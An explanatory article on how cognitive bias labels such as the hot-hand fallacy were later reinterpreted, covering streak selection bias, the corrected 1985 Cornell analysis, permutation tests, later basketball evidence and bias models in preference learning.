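# Cognitive bias labels later reinterpreted as rational or as statistical artifacts

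## What it means to call a choice biased

A cognitive bias is a pattern of judgment or choice that departs systematically from a rational standard. For about thirty years, a stock example was belief in the hot hand, the idea that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this idea in 1985 and called it a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found and corrected a sampling error in the 1985 analysis and got the opposite result from the same shot data.

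Several other biases have been reinterpreted as rational or as statistical artifacts, or nearly so. Sometimes the problem was in the data, and sometimes the researchers had applied the wrong standard or misunderstood what their participants were trying to do. A bias label is the claim that a pattern of judgment or choice departs systematically from a rational standard. That standard is called the norm, and it might be probability theory or a rule for weighing rewards now against rewards later.

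### Four claims in one label

Anyone who attaches a bias label asserts four things at once:

1. People behave in a certain way.
2. The measurement shows that they do.
3. A stated norm applies to the behaviour.
4. The experimenter has the person's task, goals and information right.

A man brings an umbrella to work on days when it stays dry, and a colleague concludes that he overestimates the chance of rain. She may be wrong about his behaviour, since he may keep the umbrella under his desk and rarely carry it. Or he may carry it, but her evidence can't show that he overestimates the chance of rain. She notices his umbrella only on dry days, because everybody has one on wet days, and even an excellent forecaster would seem to overestimate the chance of rain if only dry days were counted.

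Even if the colleague's tally is right, her complaint assumes a norm, something like "carry an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not", and that is a poor norm. If carrying the umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 10, he should carry it whenever 10 times the chance of rain exceeds 1, which is any chance above 10 percent. He should therefore carry it every day the chance of rain is 30 percent, even though he won't need it on seven in ten of those days. The colleague could also apply the right norm but be wrong about his situation. She drives home at four and may not know that he walks home at seven and has read the evening forecast, or that he is returning the umbrella to his sister.

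Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, contrast psychologists' loose use of the word with the statistical definition, in which the bias of an estimate is its average value minus the true value. By that definition, a few wrong answers don't show that people are biased. Researchers have to show that people are wrong on average across a wide range of cases and, if the label is meant as a criticism, that the error has harmful consequences. For example, people tend to give too little weight to base rates, meaning how common something is in general. This habit would make them seem too quick to believe a positive test result if researchers asked only about rare diseases, but too cautious if they asked only about common ones, so two experimenters could report opposite biases. A pattern is a statistical artifact when it comes from how researchers selected, measured or analysed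 their data rather than from the people they studied.

Another problem with norms is that reasonable people hold conflicting ones. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on how people assign blame, gives the example of "outcome bias". Psychologists call it a bias to judge an act more harshly because it turned out badly, on the view that only the agent's state of mind should count. Consequentialists hold that only consequences ultimately matter, so by their norm the mistake is to ignore outcomes, and any judgment breaks one norm or the other.

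### Kahneman, Tversky and the "bias bias"

Most of the famous labels come from the heuristics-and-biases research that Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three heuristics, or mental shortcuts: judging probability by resemblance (representativeness), judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and estimating a number by adjusting from a starting value (anchoring). They thought these shortcuts "quite useful" in general. They compared them to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which works well enough but leads people to overestimate the distance when visibility is poor.

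One of their questions described two hospitals, the larger with about 45 births a day and the smaller with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year when over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Of 95 students, 53 answered that the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more around 50 percent. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the smaller hospital would average about 55 such days a year and the larger about 25. It is hard to see which of the four claims a defender of the students would dispute.

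In another experiment, subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some subjects were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Both sets of subjects read the same sketches, so a sketch's evidence cancels out when their answers are compared. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should therefore be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high for the first set of subjects, but the two sets gave nearly identical answers. Calling these answers biased depends a bit more on the experimenter's view of the task, because the calculation applies only to subjects who believed that the sketches were really drawn at random.

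The best-known attack on this tradition is *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), in which the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that researchers tend to see systematic error where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all. He describes three ways this happens. Researchers overlook how the statistics of small samples differ from those of large ones. They mistake random error for systematic error, as when scattered guesses about causes of death seem to show that people exaggerate rare risks. They also assume that logically equivalent descriptions carry the same information, although a patient may reasonably infer a recommendation when a doctor says "90 percent survive" rather than "10 percent die".

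Gigerenzer's coin example supports his charge only in part. Most people think heads-heads-tails (HHT) is more likely than heads-heads-heads (HHH) to appear somewhere in four flips of a fair coin. Researchers had called this a fallacy because any three given flips are equally likely to produce either string. But of the sixteen possible sequences of four flips, four contain HHT and only three contain HHH. The two strings still occur equally often on average, because HHH appears twice in HHHH. So the popular answer is right about whether a string appears at least once in a longer sequence, but wrong about the next three flips, as Gigerenzer grants.

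That defence does not cover everything in the 1974 article. Tversky and Kahneman reported that people think HTHTTH is a likelier result than HHHTTT, and the bias label still fits this judgement. The two sequences are equally probable as outcomes of six flips. In a longer run, HHHTTT appears slightly sooner, after 64 flips on average against 66, because HTHTTH begins and ends with heads and so can overlap itself.

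Gigerenzer also objects to a broader argument that runs from laboratory biases to public policy. It holds that people are systematically irrational and cannot learn better, that their errors do them serious harm, and that governments should therefore steer their choices. To question the claim of harm, he cites a literature search he did with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig. They looked at over 100 studies of people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) and found none that showed anyone being drained of money as a result, which is the harm theorists usually warn of. He concedes that this lack of evidence does not prove the preferences are harmless. Probably few of the experimenters were looking for such losses.

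Gigerenzer also suggests motives for finding biases. Behavioural economics defined itself by deviations from rational choice and would have no reason to exist without them, and Exxon, facing a $5.3 billion jury award after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, paid for research that cast doubt on jurors' competence. These motives are useful to know when reading the literature, but they don't settle whether any particular label is correct. The two camps are also sometimes closer than their polemics suggest. Hahn and Harris point out that both study shortcuts that usually work and sometimes fail, and differ mainly in whether they stress the successes or the failures. Defenders of human reason, including Gigerenzer, could excuse any mistake if they were free to reject any of the four claims at will, so each rejection needs its own evidence.

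### Absent, sensible or mistaken

An argument over a bias label can end in three places, and people who write about "debunked" biases often run them together.

The pattern that a bias label describes may not exist. Wishful thinking, for example, means judging an outcome more probable because one wants it. Hahn and Harris report that decades of controlled experiments have found little evidence that desire directly raises people's estimates, familiar as wishful thinking seems. Predictions for the 2002 and 2006 football World Cups looked like an exception until the researchers traced the effect to which team had caught people's attention.

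A pattern labelled a bias can also be real and sensible. The man with the umbrella carries it on many dry days, and he is right to do so. Doctors who read mammograms similarly choose how suspicious a scan must be before they refer it for further examination. A doctor who refers doubtful scans will raise more false alarms than one who treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but this leaning is correct if a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless follow-up. The hot-hand belief now falls roughly into this category, though Miller and Sanjurjo leave open whether fans hold it too strongly.

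Finally, the pattern may be an error with an understandable cause. Suppose 10 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also flags 10 percent of the healthy. Most people cannot work out from these percentages how likely a person with a positive result is to be ill. Counts make it easy. Of 100 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 9 of the 90 who are well, so the answer is one in two. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists a problem of this type about breast cancer screening. With percentages, 21 percent of them got it right; after training in how to turn percentages into counts, 87 percent did. This is excellent evidence that such errors can be corrected, but it does not show that the untrained doctors were reasoning well, because they still misread the test result even if the number format was the cause.

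### Inferring values from choices

These distinctions matter in practice when software judges whether a choice is biased. A preference learner is an algorithm that infers what a person values from what the person does or says. If it took every act at face value, it would count each slip of the finger as a preference. It therefore needs a bias model, the part of the learner that describes how behaviour departs from what the person values.

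The most common bias model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with random errors. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a)),

where V(a) is the option's value to the person and β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. To get actual probabilities, one divides each option's exponential by the sum over all the options.

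For example, on a day with a 30 percent chance of rain, carrying an umbrella has a value of −1 and leaving it has a value of −3 (a 30 percent chance of losing 10). With β = 1, the exponentials of these values are 0.368 and 0.050, so the man carries the umbrella with probability 0.368/0.418, or 88 percent. With β = 0 the probability is 50 percent, and with β = 3 it is 99.8 percent. It approaches 100 percent as β grows without limit.

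*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann distribution from the principle of maximum entropy. If we know only the average value of a person's choices, it is the distribution that adds no further assumptions. This is a reason to use it when we know nothing else about the person, but only fairly weak support for the idea that people actually choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that marketing researchers widely use a rival family of models, in which people choose whichever option is best after random disturbances to each option's value.

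A preference learner uses the formula in reverse to infer values from choices, but it can't separate those values from β using the choices alone. If the man carries his umbrella on 88 percent of such days, the learner can infer only that β times the difference in value is 2. He may care moderately and choose fairly reliably, or care a great deal and choose erratically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states the general result that nobody can estimate β without some independent calibration of the values, and notes that the usual model for comparisons between two options sets β to 1.

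Setting β too high can lead the learner to infer the wrong values. If the man forgets his umbrella once and the learner assumes β = 1, the probability of that lapse given his true values is 12 percent, which is unremarkable. If the learner assumes β = 3, the probability is about 0.25 percent, so it will favor other values that better explain the lapse, such as indifference to getting wet. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that after a suboptimal choice the likelihood of the person's true values shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, and recommends erring on the low side.

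Noisy rationality cannot model systematic error, however, because for any choice of β it gives the better of two options at least an even chance of being chosen. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related point that the formula describes an inability to optimize and is not in itself a model of learning. A designer who believes that people err in a consistent direction has to write that into the bias model separately, as *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did for false beliefs and for plans that people abandon when the time comes to carry them out.

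Such a designer is then in the colleague's position. Suppose a learner uses the daytime forecast, which gives a 5 percent chance of rain, while the man has correctly read 30 percent for his walk home. With β = 1 and no systematic error in its bias model, the learner can explain his habit only if a soaking is a loss of 60 units to him, six times the real figure. If its bias model instead assumes that people exaggerate the chance of rain sixfold, it will infer the correct loss of 10 units. But it will also infer that he misjudges the weather, and may advise him to leave the umbrella at home.

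## The sampling error in the hot-hand study

In a 1985 paper, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky looked for the hot hand in three sets of shooting records: field goals by the Philadelphia 76ers, free throws by the Boston Celtics, and shots taken in an experiment. Field goals in games are hard to interpret because opponents guard a player more closely once he starts scoring, which could cancel out a real hot hand. The experiment was designed to remove that problem, and the paper's main conclusion depends on its results.

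### The Cornell experiment

The experimenters recruited 26 players, 14 men and 12 women, from Cornell University's basketball teams. For each player, they chose a distance from which he or she should make about half of the shots. Most players then took 100 shots, though three of the men took fewer. The players moved to a new spot after each shot and had an incentive to shoot well.

The main test compared the percentage of shots each player made immediately after three or more hits in a row with that player's percentage immediately after three or more misses in a row. On average, players made 49 percent after the hits and 45 percent after the misses. A paired t-test on the players' individual differences gave p = .49, meaning that if the true average difference were zero, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time.

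Gilovich and his colleagues concluded that a player's shots behave like coin tosses and that the nearly universal belief in the hot hand was an illusion. They argued that people underestimate how often random sequences contain streaks, so they mistake ordinary streaks for evidence of a hot hand. On this account, watching more basketball would not correct the belief, because fans would misread the random streaks in each new game too.

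Miller and Sanjurjo discovered that the test relied on a false, though seemingly obvious, assumption. It assumed that if a player has the same chance of success on every shot, the percentage made after hits should equal, on average, the percentage made after misses. Such a player's chance of success is the same after a hit as after a miss, but the percentages that a researcher calculates from 100 shots differ on average.

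### Three flips of a coin

Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times and writes down the result of each flip that comes straight after a head. The eight possible sequences are equally likely:

| Sequence | Flips recorded | Heads among them | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
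| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two sequences drop out because they have no proportion to record. The other six proportions add up to 2.5, so their average is 5/12, or about 42 percent, although every flip had a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

The coin flips are independent, and the table is consistent with that, since four of the eight recorded flips are heads. The shortfall comes from averaging over sequences. Each sequence counts equally, so a recorded flip has a weight of 1 if it is the only one in its sequence and 0.5 if there are two. Three of the four tails are alone in their sequences, but only one of the four heads is, so the tails have a total weight of 3.5 and the heads 2.5.

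Miller and Sanjurjo illustrate the same effect with a lottery that looks fair but favors the seller. A $5 ticket buys four flips of a fair coin, and the seller again records only the flips that follow a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or there is nothing to record, the seller flips four more times. Of the 14 sequences with something to record, four win, six lose and four are ties, so the ticket wins four times in ten and is worth $4.

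A gambler cannot profit from this by betting on tails after every head. Each bet has an even chance of winning, so if she always stakes the same amount, she breaks even on average. Her success rate per short session will still average more than 50 percent, because she tends to make more bets in the sessions where she does badly.

### Why a miss leaves fewer shots

The tendency of the success rate after streaks, computed within a finite sequence, to fall below the true probability is called streak selection bias. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that it is always present in sequences of this kind. Take *n* independent trials, each with the same probability *p* of success, where *p* is neither 0 nor 1. For any streak length *k* from 1 to *n* − 2, the proportion of successes straight after *k* successes has an expected value strictly below *p*. (The expectation covers only sequences with at least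 one such trial.)

They gave an informal version of the proof in The Conversation. Imagine that a researcher flips a coin 100 times, puts every flip that follows three heads into a bucket, and draws one at random. The chance that it is a head equals the expected proportion of heads in the bucket. Say she draws flip 42. If it was a head, then flips 40, 41 and 42 were all heads, so flip 43 is also in the bucket. If it was a tail, flips 43, 44 and 45 cannot be in the bucket. A tail therefore leaves fewer other flips to draw from, on average, which makes her more likely to draw flip 42. Given that she drew it, flip 42 is more likely to have been a tail than a head.

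With three flips and streaks of one, the researcher can draw only flip 2 or flip 3. If she draws flip 2, flip 1 must have been a head. If flip 2 is a head, flip 3 is also in the bucket, so she had a one-in-two chance of drawing flip 2. If flip 2 is a tail, it is the only flip in the bucket, so she was certain to draw it. Heads and tails were equally likely to begin with, so the odds are now two to one in favour of tails, and the chance of a head is 1/3. The result of flip 3 doesn't affect which flips are in the bucket, so if she draws that one, the chance of a head is still 1/2. She is equally likely to draw either flip, so the overall chance of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

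Miller and Sanjurjo (2019) explain in *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand* that the same factor of two appears in the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, goats are behind the other two, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open a different door with a goat behind it, and he opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3, and would have opened door 3 only half the time. The car is therefore twice as likely to be behind door 2 as behind door 1. Bridge players call this the principle of restricted choice.

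The bias depends on fixing the total number of flips in advance. If a researcher instead kept flipping until she had, say, ten flips that each followed three heads in a row, the proportion of heads among them would be unbiased, because a tail would no longer reduce the number of flips she counted.

### How large the bias is

For streaks of one, there is an exact formula for the expected proportion of successes:

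[n/(n − 1)] × [p − (1 − (1 − p)^n)/n] ÷ [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

With n = 3 and p = 1/2, the second bracket is 1/2 − (7/8)/3, or 5/24. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 5/16, and dividing that by 3/4 gives 5/12, which matches the table.

Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*, derives the result by a different route and writes it more simply:

p/[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] − (1 − p)/(n − 1)

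As the sequence gets longer, the first term soon becomes almost exactly *p*, which leaves a shortfall of about (1 − p)/(n − 1). For a fair coin, the expected proportion after a head is 40.5 percent with four flips, 44.5 percent with ten and 49.5 percent with a hundred. The shortfall starts to shrink only at four flips. With two flips there is no bias, because only the second can follow a head and there is no other flip to average it with.

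A bias of half a percentage point would hardly have mattered to the Cornell study, but the bias grows quickly with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads is about 46 percent after three heads in a row and 35 percent after five. A player who makes 25 percent of 100 shots would be expected to make 16 percent of those that follow three hits in a row.

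Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in their *Supplement to “Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?”*, trace the bias to two sources. The first works like drawing cards without putting them back. If a sequence of 100 flips contains 50 heads, and three of them make up the streak, then 47 heads remain among the other 97 flips, or 48.5 percent. This effect accounts for the whole bias for streaks of one, but only 1.5 of the roughly 4 missing percentage points for streaks of three. The rest comes from the way streaks overlap, because a fourth head in a row makes the next flip eligible too, while a tail rules out the next three.

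Long streaks also leave very few flips to count. In a hundred flips, on average, about 50 follow a head, but only about 12 follow three heads in a row and 3 follow five. When only three flips are counted, adding or removing one can change the proportion of heads a lot.

For streaks of two or more, Miller and Sanjurjo found no comparably simple formula. They use a program that builds up the exact distribution one flip at a time.

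### Pooling the shots

When Miller and Sanjurjo's result was still a working paper, many readers were convinced that it had to be wrong. Rinott and Bar-Hillel (2015) wrote a short note, *Comments on a “Hot Hand” Paper by Miller and Sanjurjo (2015)*, to make the result easier to accept. They point out that the success rate after a hit is one estimate divided by another. The numerator counts hits followed by another hit, and the denominator counts all hits that have a next shot. Each count is right on average, but their ratio is not, because the two counts rise and fall together and division is not linear.

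This is also why pooling helps. Over all eight three-flip sequences, the numerators add up to 4 and the denominators to 8. Dividing these totals gives 4/8, the true probability, while dividing within each sequence and then averaging the results gives 5/12. Miller and Sanjurjo prove that the pooled proportion approaches the true probability as the number of sequences grows, even if each sequence is short.

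When their shots are pooled, the Cornell players made 57 percent of the 313 shots they took after three hits and 40 percent of the 400 they took after three misses. The gap is 17 percentage points (standard error 3.7), compared with 4 points when the players' individual percentages are averaged.

This figure overstates the hot hand, though, because the 26 players differed in shooting ability. One man who made 60 percent of his shots overall took 25 shots after three hits and 6 after three misses. A woman who made 32 percent took 3 shots after three hits and 30 after three misses. The pooled comparison is therefore partly between better and worse shooters, and it would show a gap even if nobody had a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo adjusted for each player's overall ability, which brings back the streak selection bias, then corrected for that bias and found a gap of 13.9 points (standard error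 5.8). This estimate still gives most weight to the players who had the most streaks, so in principle a few very streaky shooters could produce it.

### The corrected figures

The 1985 test gave every player equal weight, as the three-flip table does with its sequences, so it had the full bias. The bias affected both halves of the comparison between shots after three hits and shots after three misses. A steady 50 percent shooter who takes 100 shots should appear to make about 46 percent after three hits. By symmetry, he should appear to miss about 46 percent after three misses, and so to make 54 percent. The expected difference is −8 points, so the observed difference of +4 was 12 points higher than expected from a coin.

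Miller and Sanjurjo first repeated the original test on the original data and got the same p = .49. They then raised each player's difference by the expected 8 points and reran the test. This time the average differed significantly from zero (p < .05).

That correction assumes that every player made half of 100 shots, but the players' overall success rates ranged from 25 to 61 percent. Miller and Sanjurjo therefore calculated a separate correction for each player from that player's success rate and number of shots. Most were between 8 and 11 points. The largest was 17 points, for a man who took only 50 shots.

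With these corrections, the average difference rises from +3 to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7 (p < .01). The starting figure is +3 rather than +4 because it excludes one woman who never took a shot after three straight hits. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 4 to 22 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association in 2015–16 was 12 points better than the median one.

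Individual results are even noisier. One man made 25 of 30 shots after three hits and 7 of 20 after three misses. Another took only three shots after three hits and missed them all, and even after correction, the difference between his shooting percentages after hits and after misses is −33 points. But the correction raises the number of players with a positive difference from 15 to 19 of the 25. If each player were equally likely to have a positive or negative difference, 19 or more would have a positive one less than 1 percent of the time.

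Rinott and Bar-Hillel had run this sign test themselves, since the working paper reported no significance tests. The test slightly favors the hot hand. A steady shooter's difference is occasionally very negative, which pulls its average below the median, so the difference will exceed its average a little more than half the time. They judged this asymmetry small with 100 shots. They endorsed the mathematics but took no position on whether the hot hand exists, partly because people attribute hot hands to particular players and a group result is weak evidence about any one of them.

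Five players individually showed a statistically significant hot hand. Testing 25 steady shooters at the 5 percent level would produce about one false positive on average, and would produce five or more less than 1 percent of the time.

The result depends somewhat on defining a streak as three hits. The corrected average is 5.4 points (standard error 3.0) after two hits and 10 points (standard error 6.9, p = .07) after four. A smaller effect after two hits would be expected if a short streak is a weak sign that a player is hot, and the estimate after four is uncertain because few shots qualify. The result is clearest at three hits, the length Miller and Sanjurjo emphasise, but they had independent reasons for choosing it. Shorter streaks dilute the measured effect, and people tend to perceive a streak from the third event onwards.

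The hot-hand study got one of the four claims in a bias label wrong, the claim about measurement. Gilovich and his colleagues were right that people believe in the hot hand, and they did their arithmetic correctly, but they compared the result with zero when a steady shooter's expected score was −8.

### Shuffling each player's shots

There is a way to test for the hot hand without calculating the bias at all. If a player has the same chance of success on every shot, then the order of the hits and misses is pure luck, and every rearrangement of them was equally likely. A permutation test uses this fact in three steps:

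1. Calculate the player's success rate after hits minus the success rate after misses.
2. Calculate the same difference for every possible rearrangement of the player's shots.
3. Find the share of rearrangements with a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Suppose a player takes six shots, making the first three and missing the last three. If a single hit or miss counts as a streak, the player made two of the three shots that followed a hit and neither of the two that followed a miss, a difference of 67 percentage points. Three hits and three misses can occur in 20 orders, and only one other order, three misses followed by three hits, gives a difference as large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10 percent, so even a record this streaky is weak evidence of a hot hand.

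The test avoids the bias because the rearrangements have it too. The average difference across the 20 orders is −20 points, so a player with a difference of zero is above the average for the shuffles. The researcher doesn't need to know about the bias, because she compares the real record with the shuffled ones, not with zero.

A player's 50 hits in 100 shots can fall in about 10^29 orders, too many to list. Miller and Sanjurjo calculate the distribution exactly with the same program they used for the bias. A large random sample of shuffles would also work.

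Many statistical tests are only approximately right in small samples. A permutation test avoids this problem when every rearrangement of the data is equally likely under the hypothesis being tested. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, prove that such a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, however few the observations and whatever measure of streakiness the researcher chooses. For shooting data, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, show that only permutation tests control this error rate exactly.

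To test the Cornell players as a group, Miller and Sanjurjo shuffled each player's shots separately, because differences in ability can look like streaks when players' shots are pooled. Again, the average difference was significant (p < .01), and five players individually showed a significant hot hand.

Ritzwoller and Romano applied a stricter standard to the same 26 players, limiting the chance of even one false positive across the whole group. Only one shooter consistently met it. He made 16 shots in a row immediately after missing 15 of 18. They also argue that the experiment was too small to detect a hot hand of plausible size in most of the other players.

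## What later evidence shows about the hot hand

Ritzwoller and Romano complain that people often conflate three questions that the corrected 1985 analysis leaves open. The first is whether a player's success ever depends on recent success, the second is how large the effect is and how many players show it, and the third is whether people overestimate it. Data Colada, a blog about the quality of behavioural research, gives a hypothetical example in which the basketball star Stephen Curry makes 45 percent of his three-point shots in general and 50 percent after making two in a row, but people believe the second figure is 60 percent. They would be right that Curry gets hot, but would overestimate his success rate after two made shots by 10 percentage points.

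### Does success ever depend on recent success?

Other researchers repeated the Cornell experiment before anyone knew about streak selection bias, so their analyses had the same flaw. In 2013, Simcha Avugos and colleagues tested Olympic-level players, who took only 40 shots each. The players made about 52 percent of their shots after three hits in a row and 54 percent after three misses, a difference of −2 points. But with so few shots, a steady 50 percent shooter has an expected difference of −20 points, so Miller and Sanjurjo put the corrected figure at about +18. This estimate is rough because the correction is ten times as large as the original difference, and because Miller and Sanjurjo had to work from published averages after Avugos and colleagues declined to share the raw data.

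In the National Basketball Association's (NBA) annual three-point contest, players have 60 seconds to shoot 25 balls, five from each of five racks around the three-point line. Jonathan Koehler and Caryn Conley studied four of these contests and found no hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo collected data from 28 years of contests and found a corrected difference of +8 percentage points among the 33 players with at least 100 shots. Eight of the 33 individually showed a significant hot hand, where chance alone would produce one or two. *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2015), an earlier version of this work, reported that 28 of the 33 shot better than usual after three or more hits and found little sign of a corresponding cold hand.

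Two more experiments, one by Jagacinski, Newell and Isaac in 1979 and one by Miller and Sanjurjo in Spain, had fewer players but many more shots from each. They also came out positive after correction:

| Study | Shots per player | Corrected difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic-level players | 40 | about +18 |
| Cornell players | 100 for most | +13 |
| NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | +8 |
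| Former college players (1979) | 540 | +7 |
| Spanish semi-professionals | 900 or more | +4 |

Miller and Sanjurjo (2024), in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, concede that the reversal of the 1985 result had relied largely on one statistic and on a dataset too small for testing individual players. They therefore applied several improved tests to four controlled datasets, with repeated sessions for the same people before and after a six-month gap. They found strong evidence of a hot hand across the datasets and within individuals over time. The repeated sessions help rule out luck, because a player who was streaky by chance in one session would not be expected to be streaky again months later.

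Ritzwoller and Romano, who are critics of this evidence, agree that shooting is not always random. They ran eight group tests on the Cornell data, applying two measures of streakiness to streaks of one, two, three and four shots, and four were significant at the 5 percent level. But the evidence depends heavily on one of the 26 players, whom they identify as Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots and soon afterwards made 16 out of 17. He also made 16 in a row after missing 15 of 18. Only about one in 10,000 random rearrangements of his shots is as streaky as the real order, so luck is a poor explanation even after allowing for the fact that he is the most extreme of 26 players.

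Without Shooter 109, only one of the eight tests is still significant. That test compares shots after three hits with shots after three misses, which was also the main comparison in 1985, so the other Cornell shooters still provide some evidence, though it is weak. The 1979 and Spanish experiments each had one exceptionally streaky player too. One such player is enough to refute the claim that basketball shots always behave like coin tosses, but his shooting is little evidence about other players.

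### How large and widespread is the effect?

To find out what the experiments could have detected, Ritzwoller and Romano chose a plausible size for the hot hand based on the differences between NBA players. In the 2018–19 season, a player at the 75th percentile for field goals (shots during play) made about 7.6 percentage points more of his shots than a player at the 25th. So they imagined a group in which half the players always shoot 50 percent, while the other half rise to 53.8 percent after three hits and fall to 46.2 percent after three misses. They consider this assumption generous because it makes a streaky player's form vary as much as ability varies between fairly good and fairly poor professionals.

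The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For a group test at the 5 percent level, their approximation in this case comes to

power ≈ Φ(s × e × √N − 1.645),

where *s* is the share of players who are streaky (0.5), *e* is the change in their chance of success (0.038), *N* is the total number of shots, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The Cornell players took 2,515 shots, which gives a power of about 24 percent. An experiment of that size would miss the imagined hot hand three times out of four. The Spanish experiment, with 8,400 shots, would detect it a little more than half the time, and a power of 80 percent would take about 17,000 shots.

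None of the four experiments that Ritzwoller and Romano examined is that large, but together they contain nearly 20,000 shots, enough for a power of about 85 percent under the formula. The agreement between datasets in the 2024 paper is therefore better evidence than any single experiment.

Low power also makes the size of the effect hard to estimate. In the imagined group, the average difference between shots after hits and shots after misses would be 3.8 points. With the Cornell study's standard error of 4.7, an estimate would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant, more than twice the true figure. Miller and Sanjurjo tried to include every controlled study, significant or not, which limits this overstatement. Still, the estimates in the table fall steadily as the number of shots per player rises. Five studies of very different players can't establish a trend, but the estimates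 of 4 to 8 points are probably more reliable than those of 13 and 18.

Miller and Sanjurjo argue that all these figures are too low, because three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot. Suppose a player makes 50 percent of his shots normally and 70 percent when hot, and that he is hot for a tenth of his shots, in long spells. After three straight hits, the chance that he is hot is only 23 percent, so he makes about 54.7 percent of his next shots. After three straight misses, he makes about 50.5 percent. Being hot raises his shooting percentage by 20 points, but the comparison shows a difference of about 4. The average effect can also be small even if a few players have large ones. The experiments can't yet distinguish a modest hot hand that many players have from a strong one that is rare.

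### Shots in real games

Most people who believe in the hot hand got the idea from watching games, where it is much harder to measure. A player who feels hot draws closer defenders and may also try harder shots. If his chance of making any given shot rises by 5 percentage points but his shots become harder by the same amount, his shooting percentage will not change.

In *Heat Check*, Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein (2014) tested whether players take harder shots after making recent ones. They used over 83,000 shots from the 2012–13 NBA season, with data from cameras that recorded the position of every player and the ball 25 times a second. For each additional hit among his last four shots, a player took his next shot about seven inches farther from the basket, with the nearest defender about half an inch closer. He was also 1.4 percentage points more likely to take his team's next shot.

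They then estimated how difficult each shot was from its location and type, the defenders' positions and who was shooting. They measured heat as a player's success rate over his last four shots minus the rate expected for shots of that difficulty. By this measure, a player who has just made five easy layups is barely hot, while one who has made three out of five very hard shots is hotter. With the difficulty of the next shot held constant, each additional hit in the last four raised the chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points. When they measured heat by the plain success rate instead, they found a significant cold hand. The positive result therefore depends on their definition of "hot", which they admit is not the usual one.

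In *Hot Shots*, Lantis and Nesson (2019) analyzed about 516,000 free throws and 2,074,000 field goal attempts from twelve NBA seasons. Free throws are unguarded shots from a fixed line, so they avoid most of the problems with game data. A player who had made his previous free throw was about 2 percentage points more likely to make the next, and one who had made four in a row was 4.5 points more likely. Jeremy Arkes had earlier found an effect of 2 to 3 points in a single season's data, according to *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026).

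Lantis and Nesson found no hot hand in field goals once they accounted for the difficulty of the previous shot, and three hits in a row lowered the chance of making the next shot by 0.6 percentage points. They also think that Bocskocsky and colleagues' method, which uses estimated shot difficulty in a second regression, probably gives biased results. But the two studies' estimates of the effect of one extra hit differ by only about half a percentage point. Neither group of researchers could fully observe how hard a shot was (the cameras could not record a defender's raised arms, for instance), and both had to use recent hits as a rough sign of who was hot.

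Lantis and Nesson later offered an explanation for the contrast between free throws and field goals. They found that in the three-point contests from 1986 to 2019, a hit made the next hit more likely only if the player shot from the same spot. After moving to a new rack, a player who had made three in a row did no better than one who had missed. Nesson suggests in Wake Forest University's *'Hot hand' is real, but there's a catch* that moving disrupts whatever physical rhythm produces the effect, which would make a hot hand unlikely in most game situations.

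This explanation fits free throws well, but it fits the Cornell experiment less well, since players there moved after every shot and still showed a hot hand on average. That average may depend too heavily on Shooter 109. The contest data may also be too sparse to rule out a hot hand that continues after a player moves, because only 4 of the 24 shots that follow another shot in a round come right after a change of rack.

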